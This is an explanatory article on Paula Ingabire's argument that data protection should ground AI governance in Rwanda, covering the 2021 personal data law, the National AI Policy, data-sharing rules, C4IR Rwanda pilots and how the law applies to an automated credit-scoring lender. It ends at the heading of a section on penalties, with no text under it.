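# Paula Ingabire on data protection as the basis for AI governance in Rwanda

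## Ingabire's ministry and the policies it built, 2018 to 2026

Paula Ingabire, a Rwandan computer engineer, has been the country's Minister of ICT and Innovation since October 2018. Before that, she led national e-government and cybersecurity programmes at the Rwanda Development Board, the state investment agency, according to the World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire*. She also coordinated Kigali Innovation City, a government project to build a pan-African technology hub, and Smart Africa, an initiative to use broadband for economic growth across the continent. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *About The Ministry* lists degrees from the former Kigali Institute of Science and Technology and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 21 October 2026, she urged young people at a 10,000-person meeting with President Paul Kagame to learn digital skills online, according to allAfrica's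 *Rwanda* (2026).

While Ingabire has been minister, Rwanda has adopted its first general law on personal data, a national AI policy and rules for sharing data between government offices. All three are part of data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share, store and use data, but they differ greatly in legal force. The 2021 data protection law binds both companies and public bodies, and some breaches carry prison terms. The policies assign tasks to state institutions and depend mostly on the government to carry them out.

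### Who does what

MINICT, the ministry Ingabire heads, mostly writes rules and leaves others to enforce them. Under *Prime Minister's Order No 083/03 of 14/08/2020*, in the Official Gazette (2020), it prepares laws on information technology and innovation, draws up national policies, checks how far they are carried out and supervises its agencies. The Cabinet must approve bills and policies, and parliament must pass the bills. The Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), the government's digital services agency, supplies the systems public bodies use to store and exchange data.

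The National Cyber Security Authority (NCSA) enforces the 2021 law through its Data Protection and Privacy Office. The 2017 law that created the authority, published in the Official Gazette (2017), put it under the Office of the President, not MINICT. Its functions, as listed in the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies*, include advising the President on defending the country's interests in cyberspace and gathering intelligence on threats to national security there. On paper, the authority is therefore separate from the ministry behind the data law, although people do move between them. In September 2025, Kagame made Eraste Rurangwa, until then acting head of the data protection office, permanent secretary at MINICT, the ministry's top civil service post, according to The New Times' *Kagame makes new appointments in cabinet, PM's office*.

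### The making of the 2021 law

The *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy*, in the Official Gazette (2021), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including location data and online identifiers as well as names and identity numbers. A data controller is the person or body that decides how to process such data, and a data processor processes it on a controller's behalf. For instance, a hospital that keeps patient records is a controller, and a company that stores the records for the hospital is a processor. The two need a written contract. Both definitions cover public bodies, so a ministry with a database of citizens is also a controller.

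Work on a data protection law began well before Ingabire took office. A presentation from the ITU (2013), the United Nations telecommunications agency, contained draft definitions of sensitive personal information and cross-border data flows for Rwanda. In June 2014 the African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, which Rwanda ratified by presidential order on 18 September 2019. The convention requires its signatories to pass a data protection law and set up an authority, as The New Times' *Is digital Rwanda upping its data privacy shield?* (2020) explained. Rwanda had therefore committed internationally to legislating before consultation on its own bill started, so it is hard to see the law purely as the first step in an AI strategy, however the government used it later.

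RISA opened the consultation in January 2020, with support from the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda (C4IR Rwanda), a technology-policy centre set up with the World Economic Forum. The Cabinet approved the bill on 27 October that year (The New Times, *Rwanda moves tighten data protection privacy*). Ingabire then explained it to lawmakers, arguing from the constitution that privacy is a fundamental right and that protecting individuals' data is an increasingly relevant part of it (The New Times, *MPs back personal data protection and privacy bill*). The Chamber of Deputies adopted the law on 12 August 2021, with 59 votes in favour and two spoiled ballots (The New Times, *Parliament votes personal data protection privacy law*). Kagame signed it on 13 October, and the government published it two days later.

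Under Article 70, the data protection law came into force on 15 October 2021, the day it was published in the Official Gazette. Article 67 gave controllers and processors "already in operation" up to two years, until 15 October 2023, to comply. On that wording, an organisation that started handling personal data in 2022 had no grace period. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* puts the deputies' vote in October 2021 and the law's effective date in October 2023, but the Official Gazette contradicts both dates.

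The NCSA launched its data protection office on 31 March 2022, at the official opening of C4IR Rwanda, according to DataGuidance's *Rwanda*. More than five months of the transition had passed by then, so existing organisations had a dedicated office to consult for about the last year and a half of it.

MINICT announced the law in its statement *Rwanda Passes New Law Protecting Personal Data* and gave it four goals: citizens' agency over their data, secure data flows, certainty for businesses and investors, and a data-driven economy. The ministry also warned that poor compliance could shut Rwandan organisations out of cross-border business. The statement mentions artificial intelligence once, in a remark by Crystal Rugege, the managing director of C4IR Rwanda, about technologies that need massive amounts of data. Ingabire's remarks in the statement concern digital transformation in general.

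### Older plans for using data

Rwanda was making plans to exploit data years before it had a general law to protect personal data. HSE University's *E-Government Development in Rwanda* traces the digital plans back to Vision 2020, a long-term development programme from 2000. Three national infrastructure plans covered the years to 2015. The Smart Rwanda Master Plan, which followed, was for the digital transformation of seven sectors, including health, education and agriculture.

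The National Data Revolution Policy followed in 2017, the year before Ingabire became minister. The policy, now online as the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Rwanda Data Revolution Policy* (2025), contains a five-year implementation plan and adopts the master plan's goal of a fully digital government that uses big data and analytics. Ingabire inherited all of these documents as minister, though she had already been in charge of carrying out national technology programmes in her earlier job. The ICT Master Plan for 2021 to 2025 is the only digital transformation strategy that belongs wholly to her tenure. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *National Data Governance Framework* (2025) describes that plan's aims as a data-driven economy, digital public services and government systems that can work together.

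These plans set targets for ministries and agencies but do not legally bind companies. A citizen with a complaint about a leaked medical file would have to rely on the 2021 law.

### The National AI Policy of 2023

The Cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023. Digital Watch's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* dates its copy to April 2022, but the policy's work plan begins with the 2023/24 financial year, which fits the later date better. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) developed the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA). The German development agency GIZ, C4IR Rwanda and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, supported them. MINICT's *The National AI Policy* groups its recommendations into six priority areas. Three of these are "enablers": skills, computing infrastructure and data, which is listed third and has no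 special rank.

According to the policy, Rwanda has too little digitised data, and most of what public and private bodies hold is inaccessible. Its remedies mainly aim to increase the supply of data. A task force from several sectors would write protocols for sharing data, and a multi-year programme at MINICT would make public datasets fit for training AI models. Procurement guidelines would reward data sharing in public projects, such as new data centres or telecom licences. The policy also includes a feasibility study for a sharing platform and a plan for local data businesses, starting with simple work such as labelling. MINICT and C4IR Rwanda, together or separately, lead all seven activities under this heading.

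The government would measure success by the size, in bytes, of the open AI-ready data available to researchers and innovators, and by how often people open or download those datasets. Neither indicator would detect a privacy failure. Elsewhere in the plan, cloud providers have to register with the NCSA, as the 2021 law requires, and officials are to publish guidance on how privacy legislation applies to cloud computing. RURA's ethical guidelines for AI cover further risks, but the plan is to promote them and count how many companies adopt them, rather than make them compulsory.

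To carry out this work, the policy recommended creating a Responsible AI Office inside MINICT during the policy's first year. The office would coordinate institutions, monitor and evaluate the work plan, and represent Rwanda in international forums on AI. The mandate described in the policy includes no power to license or inspect AI systems or to fine their owners. In June 2026 the Cabinet approved a National AI Agency with a similar coordinating role, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

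The policy assigns work to public bodies and proposes incentives for everyone else. It creates no new legal duties for firms that build AI products in Rwanda. If a product processes personal data, the firm's obligations come from the 2021 law.

### Sharing data between government bodies

The data law left officials who held public data unsure what they could still share and when, according to Cenfri, a policy research organisation, in The New Times' *Establishing data sharing protocol within government agencies*. Cenfri drafted the policy meant to solve this problem, so it is not a neutral source. The worry is still plausible, because the law treats sharing as a form of processing and attaches criminal penalties to unlawful disclosure.

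The Cabinet adopted the resulting National Data Sharing Policy on 26 May 2025. It covers data sharing between government institutions, not the publication of open data. According to The New Times' *What you should know about the new govt data sharing policy*, the shared data can range from anonymised statistics to names, addresses and medical records. An institution first registers as a sharing entity, then applies for specific data and states why it wants them. If the reviewers approve the request, the institution receives the data through an official platform built by RISA.

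Several controls apply along the way:

- The request needs a valid legal basis, and the provider should hand over only the minimum necessary.
- Institutions should strip out personal identifiers where they can, and may not put the data to a new purpose without further approval.
- Both sides must protect the data with measures such as encryption and access controls, and neither may pass them to third parties without authorisation.
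- Citizens keep their rights to see, correct or delete their information.

Reviewers also apply the Five Safes, a checklist that covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. If a health ministry wanted school records, for example, reviewers would ask whether the purpose is appropriate, whether the staff are trustworthy, whether the system is secure, and whether the records or the results drawn from them could expose a pupil.

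Sources differ on who those reviewers are. The New Times calls them the Data Sharing Commission. In *Rwanda charts a new course for government data sharing*, technology policy specialist Ridwan Oloyede says a Data Governance Unit approves requests. Cenfri's *Introduction to the Rwanda National Data Sharing Policy* (2025) places that unit at the national statistics institute, with RISA in charge of the technology and MINICT overseeing the whole arrangement.

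Oloyede explains that the policy requires agencies to use the platform for all sharing within government and to sign legally binding data sharing agreements. In this respect it is stricter than most policies of its kind, but he notes that it contains little detail on penalties. An agency that bypassed the platform to send another agency anonymous crop statistics would break government policy but face no obvious sanction. If it sent patient files without a legal basis, it would break the 2021 law. The policy cannot loosen that law, and Cenfri states that sharing personal data requires strict compliance with it.

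In November 2025 the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda introduced the *National Data Governance Framework*. Every public institution, including local governments and state-owned enterprises, must assign responsibility for its data, enforce common standards on quality and documentation, and comply with the data protection law. The framework does not cover private data. Accompanying guidelines, available on the institute's *National Data Governance Framework* page, sort government data into four classes by sensitivity and value. Although its wording is mandatory, the framework is an administrative instrument, which the institute enforces through performance indicators and a scale of institutional maturity. The framework also acknowledges that agencies work in isolation, data quality is uneven and technical expertise is in short supply.

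MINICT puts the investment in the effort at 10 billion Rwandan francs in *TechHubChronicles April August 2025* (2025), and the phases run from 2025 to 2029. The government planned to launch the platform in 2026, according to The New Times' *Govt moves ahead with data sharing platform to go live in 2026*, which expected private actors to use it too. That would go beyond a policy written for exchanges between government agencies and include companies that the governance framework does not cover. By 7 May 2026 the statistics institute had its Data Governance Unit, but Cenfri's *What will determine the success of Rwanda's data governance push?* (2026) described the institutional structure as still emerging and the move from owning data to governing it as work that remained.

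## Ingabire's case for starting with data

Ingabire has made her case for starting with data in pieces, in speeches, interviews and articles between 2021 and 2026. Most of them concern the digital economy, with AI as one part of it. She came closest to making the full case in *How Rwanda can leverage the Fourth Industrial Revolution to strengthen post-COVID-19 resilience*, published on 31 March 2022, the day C4IR Rwanda opened. She wrote that the centre "has prioritized data governance as a foundational enabler for growth". She was referring to growth in general, and turned to AI only later in the article.

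The strongest version of Ingabire's argument starts from AI systems' need for data, and much of the useful data describes people. Those people cannot police its use themselves, so the state has to set rules that both they and the institutions holding the data can trust. The same rules reassure foreign investors and allow data to cross borders. Once the data rules are in place, the government can test narrower AI rules in small pilots and revise them as the technology changes. Ingabire has made most of these points separately, but the links between them are an inference.

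### Privacy and trust

When Ingabire presented the data protection bill to deputies on 6 May 2021, she gave a practical reason for it as well as the constitutional one. In remarks reported by The New Times, she said that cars, payment systems and homes generate data about people whether or not they own a device, and that it is increasingly "beyond the ability of individuals themselves to control" how others share and process it. Consent alone cannot solve that problem, because a patient cannot refuse if she does not know that a clinic's software passes on her records. The organisations holding the data therefore need duties of their own. Ingabire singled out private developers of financial and health systems, which collect a lot of personal data.

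Ingabire comes close to saying that people and institutions share data only under rules they trust. Her 2022 article describes the law as an essential step towards an innovation-driven economy that "preserves the trust and privacy of its citizens", which presents trust as something to protect rather than as a condition for sharing. In an October 2021 statement from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, she called the law "the necessary foundation" for a "data-empowered society" and wanted government institutions to be the first to meet its standard. This suggests that the state must take good care of its own records before it asks others for theirs.

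The debate on the bill also produced some evidence against the premise. John Rukurwabyoma, a deputy who supported the bill, said that Rwandans generally provide personal data openly. If so, citizens were already sharing their data without a trusted law, and the law mainly served to protect them. Institutions differ, because the law left some officials unsure what they could share.

### Investors and data that cross borders

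Ingabire's ministry warned in its 2021 statement that breaches of data protection law could put off foreign companies, but her own remarks in the statement do not mention investment.

She does argue that data should be able to cross borders. In the 2022 article she wrote that Africa needs to harmonise its data governance to get the full benefit of the continent's free trade agreement. She made a similar case for technology policy in general in an interview with Akim Benamara, *Harmonized Regulations and Policies Key to Innovation and Growth in Africa* (2023). Harmonised rules would let a company that serves customers in several countries follow one set of procedures. But Rwanda cannot harmonise the rules alone, because other governments have to pass them too. Rwanda's own law also restricts the storage of personal data abroad.

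In the ministry's 2021 statement, it was Crystal Rugege of C4IR Rwanda who extended the point to AI. She argued that countries need strong data governance, including rules that let data cross borders, to get the most from such technologies.

### Data as the base for other technologies

On the day of the launch, Ingabire told The New Times that the centre would concentrate on AI and data because both matched the country's priorities and because "AI and data (especially)" were necessary for a solid foundation under other technologies of the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the Forum's term for advances such as robotics and connected devices. She states this premise here too, but she treats AI as part of the foundation alongside data, rather than something Rwanda would build on top of it.

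By 2025 Ingabire was listing data as one of several prerequisites for AI. In a podcast covered by Kagina in *Minister Ingabire urges innovators to build AI solutions with values, ethics*, she also named skills, computing power, the regulatory environment and practical uses. At the AI summit in Paris that February, she estimated that talent made up "maybe 60 per cent" of the focus of Rwanda's policy and strategy, according to The New Times' *Paris* (2025). In an opinion piece, allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha puts the share of the National AI Policy devoted to skills at roughly 70 per cent and concludes that Rwanda deliberately chose to build human understanding of AI before writing rules for it.

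Both figures are evidence against the idea that data is the top priority in Rwanda's AI plans. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a data law should come before other laws, because a government can train engineers and draft legislation at the same time.

Ingabire has since given a more direct reason why data matters to AI. She told an East African Community science conference that systems trained on foreign data "may misdiagnose patients, misread markets, and misclassify crops", as Nkurunziza reported in *Africa Must Build Its Own AI, Says Rwanda's ICT Minister*. In Paris she had given an example of local work, in which start-ups raised the accuracy of a model for Kinyarwanda, the national language, from about 16 to about 86 per cent in some eight months. This is a strong argument for collecting Rwandan data but a weaker one for protecting it. The two aims can conflict, since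 a larger collection of patient records exposes more patients if it leaks.

### Regulation that keeps pace

Ingabire has argued for adaptable regulation more consistently than for any other part of her case. In 2022 she wrote that governments everywhere have been too slow to balance the benefits and risks of new technology, and that African countries could gain an advantage by doing it faster. Her model was the draft drone policy that allowed Zipline, a drone delivery company, to run a pilot in Rwanda. In a March 2024 speech reported by The New Times, she asked for "progressive and agile" regulation and called robust data protection essential to digital governance.

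At the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025, Ingabire pointed to regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies test a product while regulators watch and learn. This account comes from Amutorine's *Reflections from Kigali*, written for the Datasphere Initiative, which promotes sandboxes. David Kanamugire, the head of the NCSA, which enforces the data law, took a similar position there. He described impact assessments, which examine a project's risks to people's rights, as one way to keep regulation flexible.

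In November 2025, Ingabire told Akim Benamara in *Rwanda's Digital Blueprint* (2025) that Rwanda does not necessarily "wait for a perfect environment where you have the right regulations". This suggests she does not think rules must always precede technology. One way to reconcile the remark with her case for starting with data protection is to treat the data law as a minimum that applies everywhere, while allowing experiments that meet it, though she has not put it that way herself.

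### Should AI regulation wait?

In these statements Ingabire argues only that data governance is a foundation, not that AI regulation should wait. At the centre's launch she said that AI raises problems of privacy, inclusion and equity that Rwanda needs to get ahead of. The National AI Policy, in Digital Watch's copy, recommends stronger AI regulation alongside better access to data. When about 150 members of parliament and parliamentary staff attended a day of AI training in November 2025, she called it an important first step towards effective AI governance in government institutions, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI* (2025).

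Only Rugege comes close to arguing for delay. In the Brookings Institution's 2024 podcast *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa*, she said that few people in Rwanda used AI yet and that strong governance instruments were therefore "not really appropriate". She said the country did not know enough about how AI would affect it, and that the government preferred a policy that would encourage innovation and still include guardrails. Her reasoning has some force, because a detailed law on a technology that hardly anyone uses would rest mostly on guesses. But her own centre was already testing AI for use by health workers, where mistakes can hurt people even if there are few systems. Although Rugege was describing the government's approach, she was giving her own judgement rather than Ingabire's.

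### C4IR Rwanda, the "do-tank"

Ingabire turned the argument into rules mainly through C4IR Rwanda. Her ministry and the World Economic Forum set it up in 2020, according to the Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy*. Rugege, who had established Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Kigali, left the university to run the centre. Its first three-year strategy focused on the laws and policies Rwanda would need for AI and other technologies that depend on data. Kagame presided over the formal launch on 31 March 2022, when the centre became the first in Africa to join the Forum's network, according to the Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022).

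Ingabire called the centre a "do-tank" rather than a think-tank, meaning that it would bring officials and companies together to test rules on a real product, revise them quickly and then extend them more widely. For example, C4IR Rwanda would work with a hospital and a start-up to draft terms for sharing scans, where a think-tank might publish a paper on the subject.

The centre's first big job was the more conventional one of reviewing the draft data law. According to Rugege, work on the law began in mid-2019, about a year before the centre existed, and a review of the draft was one of Ingabire's first requests. The reviewers thought the draft did not fully account for its effects on different groups, from banks and telecoms companies to very small businesses and cloud providers based abroad. The centre therefore led a series of consultations, where participants considered how easily a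 tiny firm could comply and how consent should work when part of the population is not digitally literate. Rugege said the aim was to avoid simply measuring the bill against the European Union's data protection regulation, which was written for a very different economy.

In its launch announcement, the Forum credits the centre with a "leading role" in developing the law, while the ministry said the centre "supported" its development. "Leading" seems generous, given that a draft already existed and RISA had started the consultation.

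### What the pilots tested

The centre's best-known pilot involved Babylon, a digital health company that had worked in Rwanda under the name Babyl since 2016, as Lovell noted in *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda*. Patients book appointments and consult doctors and nurses by phone. The AI tool asks about symptoms and helps call-centre nurses decide what care a patient needs. Babylon adapted it to Rwanda's language, diseases, culture and referral system, according to HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022).

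The pilot, which HTN dates to November 2021, applied the safety, accountability and transparency principles from the Forum's Chatbots RESET framework for chatbots in healthcare. The framework also includes data protection, but the Rwandan pilot did not apply that principle, which weakens it as an example of starting with data.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework*, the Forum published the outcome as questions and answers with the service provider. The Forum concluded that the experience reinforced the benefits of using the framework. That conclusion relies heavily on a company's account of its own product, and it concerns the framework, not whether patients received better advice. The pilot's scale is also uncertain, because the Forum's launch announcement linked it to more than 4,000 consultations a day, whereas Babylon gave "up to 4,000" for its whole Rwandan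 service.

The Forum also says the data law "paved the way" for AI triage, but the dates give that claim little support. Babyl had been treating patients for five years before the law existed, and the pilot took place weeks after the law came into force, when existing organisations still had almost two years to comply. The Forum presented the framework as "soft governance", a way to adopt AI responsibly while regulation lags behind. The pilot fits Ingabire's argument for trying out rules in practice much better than the claim that a data law had to come first.

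The work with Insightiv, a Rwandan radiology start-up, bears more directly on her case. Insightiv was developing a platform to send scans from hospitals without radiologists to specialists elsewhere, with AI to help with diagnosis. Rwanda had only 11 practising radiologists for 11 million people in 2014, according to Devex's *Q&A*. Such a system has to be tested on real patients' scans, and hospitals need to know on what terms they may share them. C4IR Rwanda helped Insightiv validate its product with the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the national health agency, and worked with the company to design a data-sharing framework for the validation. Ingabire described the arrangement to The New Times on launch day without giving results. She expected an agreement with the backers of a health technology hub to extend similar help to its 30 start-ups.

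Later projects have followed the same pattern. By October 2024 the centre and a local start-up, Digital Umuganda, had built a translation model so that community health workers could consult AI in Kinyarwanda, and researchers were comparing the AI's answers with Rwandan doctors' decisions. A "silent" trial, in which the AI's advice does not affect patients' care, began enrolling health workers in July 2025, according to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). Rugege also described a planned research platform with the Rwanda Biomedical Centre. The partners would design its data governance framework first and then pilot it with data from the health worker project. Of the centre's projects, this one follows the order in Ingabire's argument most closely.

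### The Forum's 2020 roadmap

The Forum's work from before the launch also contains the idea that a country needs a basic data law before it can make the most of new technology. The World Economic Forum's *A Roadmap for Cross-Border Data Flows* (2020), published in June of that year and produced with the Bahrain Economic Development Board, a state investment agency, offered governments model policies for sharing data across borders. It warned that growing restrictions would limit the benefits of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda digital transformation* later summarised a major lesson from the roadmap as the need for "foundational data protection laws". This reasoning suits Rwanda's position because a country without advanced computing facilities has to send data to servers abroad, which is easier when both sides trust each other's laws.

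The head of Rwanda's new centre contributed to the project's launch webinar, according to the Bahrain Economic Development Board's *World Economic Forum launches global Roadmap to promote 'critical' flow of data* (2020). The Forum reports that Bahrain shared its experience of similar legislation while Rwanda prepared its own. Bahrain had its own interest in freer data flows because it had passed a law to let foreign governments keep jurisdiction over data stored in Bahraini data centres, which makes the country more attractive as a host.

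The roadmap plausibly influenced how officials justified Rwanda's law, but it cannot be the law's origin, because drafting had begun a year earlier and the African Union's convention already required such legislation. Like the roadmap, Ingabire's 2022 article pairs a national privacy law with cross-border data flows, though she does not cite the roadmap.

The Forum is also a partner in the project whose results it praises. Ingabire sits on its board of trustees and on the advisory board of its network of centres, according to her World Economic Forum biography, so her endorsement of the centre and the Forum's endorsement of Rwanda's law do not independently confirm each other.

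## What the 2021 law requires of an AI system

Ingabire's case for starting with data depends on how much of an AI system the 2021 law covers. The law, as published in the Official Gazette, never mentions artificial intelligence, but it applies to AI because it covers any processing of personal data, automated or not. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists it among Rwanda's AI policies.

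A loan application shows how the duties apply together. Suppose a foreign lender with no office in Rwanda offers small loans to people in Kigali through a phone app. The app collects each applicant's name, identity number, income, number of dependants and mobile-money history. A model on a foreign company's cloud servers turns these into a credit score, and the app rejects anyone below a cut-off without human review. The lender is the data controller and the cloud company is its data processor.

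### Before the first application

Article 2 covers foreign controllers and processors if they process the personal data of people located in Rwanda. Nationality is irrelevant, so a Kenyan student applying from Kigali has the same protection as a Rwandan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a foreign firm only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. Rwanda's text has no such condition, although *A Strategic Guide to Data Protection and Privacy in East Africa* (2026), by the law firm KTA Advocates, interprets it as including a similar one. The law would cover the lender with or without that condition.

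Article 39 requires the lender to appoint a representative in Rwanda in writing. The lender must also register with the NCSA, in an application that describes the data, the purposes, the recipients, the destination countries, and the risks and how it will prevent them. The NCSA has 30 working days to issue a certificate to an applicant that meets the requirements. If the facts behind the certificate later change, the lender has 15 working days to report the change. The NCSA's data protection office issued a registration guide on 29 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *DPO registration guide for Data Controllers and Data Processors*, less than four months before the transition period ended.

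The cloud company has similar duties, because Articles 2, 29 and 39 cover processors. On a plain reading, a global cloud provider that serves one small lender in Kigali needs its own certificate and representative. An opinion piece, The New Times' *Strengthening Rwanda's data protection culture* (2025), reports that many organisations, including foreign ones, have taken steps such as registering, appointing representatives and seeking approval to send or store data abroad, but it gives no figures.

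The lender also needs a data protection officer. Article 40 requires one at any company or public body that processes personal data, except the courts. The GDPR exempts most private firms unless their core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. In Rwanda even a two-person start-up needs an officer, although the officer can be a contractor.

### A lawful reason for each use

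Every use of personal data needs one of the eight grounds in Article 46:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person, or steps they request before signing one
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests, which the law defines as matters of life or death
- a task in the public interest or under official authority
- the duties of a public entity
- the legitimate interests of the controller or of a third party that receives the data, unless the person's rights outweigh them
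- research that the relevant institution has authorised.

The lender can use the contract ground to score an applicant, because she has asked for a loan. If it keeps her application to train the next version of its model, it would need her consent or a legitimate interest, because that training is not necessary for her loan. Article 37 also prohibits processing that is incompatible with the original purpose, and Article 52 requires the lender to destroy the data once that purpose is fulfilled, with exceptions for consent and authorised research, among others. The law does not settle whether training a credit model is compatible with assessing one person's credit.

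Article 14 requires controllers to request data directly from the person concerned. They may use other sources if the data are public, or if the person deliberately made them public or agreed to the collection. A fourth exception allows any collection that "complies with the provisions of this Law", which is circular and makes the article a weak limit. The lender would be safest asking applicants before it obtains their mobile-money history from a phone company. A developer that gathers public social media posts to train a model could use the exceptions for public data, but would still need a legal ground under Article 46.

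The law allows fewer grounds for processing sensitive data, which include health, biometric information, political opinion, criminal records, social origin and "family details". "Family details" could cover the lender's routine question about dependants. Article 10 allows processing with consent, to carry out legal obligations or exercise the person's specific legal rights, to protect vital interests, for medicine and public health, or for archives, research and statistics. It has no general ground for contracts or legitimate interests, so in practice the lender needs consent. Article 21 applies the same limits to automated processing that evaluates a person.

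A model can also infer sensitive facts that nobody entered, such as a likely illness from regular clinic payments in a mobile-money record. The law's definition of sensitive data may include those payments because it covers information "revealing" a person's health status, but the text does not deal with inference directly.

### What the applicant can find out

When the lender collects the data, Article 42 requires it to tell the applicant that it makes automated decisions and to inform her about "the logic involved", the significance and the expected consequences for her. A notice might explain that a model weighs income against past repayments and that a low score leads to refusal. The lender can skip the notice if providing it would take "disproportionate effort", but that would be hard to argue for an app that already displays a form.

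This explanation comes before the decision and describes the system in general. The law gives a rejected applicant no explicit right to learn why the model rejected her. Under Article 18 she can ask for a copy of her data and ask why it is processed, where it came from and which third parties have access to it. If the lender recorded her income wrongly, she can have it corrected under Article 24. Article 18 does not mention the logic of automated decisions, whereas the GDPR's right of access includes it.

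### The impact assessment

Article 38 requires an impact assessment where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It lists five cases:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, as the basis for decisions that affect them
- large-scale processing of sensitive data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area
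- processing that the NCSA has identified as high-risk
- the use of new technologies to process personal data.

The law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's economic situation, health or reliability. Credit scoring fits this definition, so the lender needs an assessment whether or not it holds sensitive data. The item on new technologies could also cover many other AI products that use personal data, including ones that make no decisions about anyone. But the law does not define "new", and lenders have used simple statistics to score credit for decades.

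The duty is broad, but Article 38 does not set out what an assessment must contain, or require the lender to publish it or send it to the NCSA. It also sets no deadline, though KTA Advocates sensibly read it as requiring the lender to finish the assessment before processing starts. Kenya's law is more demanding because controllers there must submit the assessment to the regulator at least 60 days before processing begins, as KTA Advocates explain. In Rwanda, the NCSA would learn something about the risks from the lender's registration, which must describe them.

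### Decisions without a person

Article 21 is the article most directly relevant to AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing of their personal data, such as profiling, if those decisions may have legal or significant consequences for them. Legal consequences negatively affect a person's legal status or rights. Significant consequences have a comparable impact and negatively affect the person's behaviour or choices.

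Refusing a loan probably has significant consequences, since it can stop someone from paying school fees or buying stock for a shop. Both definitions require an adverse effect, so an applicant who gets her loan on good terms would have little basis for a complaint. The law does not define "solely". If an employee approved every rejection without reading the file, the lender could claim that a person had made the decision, and the text would not clearly rule that out.

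The right has three exceptions. It does not apply if the decision:

- rests on the person's explicit consent
- is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between her and the controller
- has authorisation in a law that binds the controller and comes with suitable measures to protect her rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

The lender can easily use the first exception by adding a box to the app where applicants give explicit consent. The app can then keep rejecting people automatically. The second exception is less certain to apply, because the lender would have to show that it needs a fully automated decision to offer the loan, and many lenders still use staff.

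The GDPR was one of the texts that inspired the drafters, according to The New Times' *How does general data protection law affect you*, and its Article 22 contains almost the same right and the same three exceptions. The main difference is that under the GDPR, a controller that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Rwanda's Article 21 has no equivalent requirement and mentions safeguards only in the exception for decisions authorised by law. The Kinyarwanda, English and French versions all place the safeguards there. Parliament adopted the law in Kinyarwanda, so the gap does not come from the English translation.

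No other article gives the applicant a right to human review. Under Article 19 she can ask the lender to stop processing that causes her "loss, sadness or anxiety", and she can appeal to the NCSA if she is not satisfied with the answer. Article 64 lets the NCSA settle disputes under the law, and a court can hear the case afterwards. The people reviewing her complaint would consider whether the lender broke the law, but she would have no right to have a loan officer reconsider the application.

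### Sending and storing data abroad

The example involves foreign servers, so the lender must also comply with Articles 48 to 50. Article 48 allows transfers to a third party outside Rwanda with the NCSA's authorisation, with the person's consent, or where the transfer is necessary for one of several reasons, such as a contract with her. The article does not specify whether these are alternatives. PwC's guide *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* (2026) treats authorisation and consent as both compulsory. The article's structure suggests otherwise, because one of the listed reasons is to protect the vital interests of someone who is incapable of consenting, which would make no sense if consent were always necessary.

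Read literally, Article 48 may not cover data that the lender sends to the cloud company as its processor, because the law's definition of "third party" excludes data processors. PwC takes the broader view that everyday use of foreign cloud platforms counts as a transfer. PwC sells help with these applications, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but a cautious lender would probably follow that reading.

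According to PwC, an authorisation names the recipients, purposes and countries, and requires the lender to anonymise the data before transfer. Anonymisation would complicate credit scoring, because the lender cannot return a decision to an applicant if nobody can link the data to her.

Article 49 requires a written contract with the foreign recipient and lets the NCSA prescribe its form, though the NCSA had not yet done so when PKF's *Data Protection in Rwanda 2023* (2023) came out. The same article says that several items in Article 48, including the one on NCSA authorisation, "do not apply" to a public body exercising its functions, but the meaning of this clause is unclear. It could mean that a health ministry does not need authorisation to send patient records to a foreign AI company. But Article 48 is a list of permissions, so the clause could equally mean that the ministry cannot use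 those items and must rely on another permission, such as public interest. The GDPR has a similar clause that works in the second way, but it still lets public bodies rely on a regulator's approval.

Article 50 requires controllers and processors to store personal data in Rwanda unless they hold an NCSA certificate that allows them to store it elsewhere. This applies to the lender even though its whole business is abroad. PwC reports that the approval lists each platform, so if the lender moved its model and data to a different cloud, it would have to notify the NCSA and might need a new approval. PwC says a company in this position typically needs separate approvals to register, to transfer data and to host it.

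### If the data leak

A processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach within 48 hours of discovering it, and the controller then has 48 hours to notify the NCSA. If the cloud company discovered a theft of the lender's files at 9 a.m. on Monday, it could wait until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to warn the lender. The lender would then have until 9 a.m. on Friday, four days after the discovery, to notify the NCSA.

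The lender must also send a report within 72 hours, covering the type of breach, the approximate number of people affected where possible, and the measures taken. Article 44 does not specify when the 72 hours start. If they run from when the lender learned of the theft, the report would be due on Saturday morning. The lender must also tell the applicants if the breach is likely to put their rights at high risk, unless protection such as encryption has made such a risk unlikely.

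The law defines a breach as a security failure in which someone unlawfully destroys, loses, alters, discloses or gains access to data, so a model that wrongly rejects a thousand people would not trigger any of the law's breach deadlines.

### What a violation would cost

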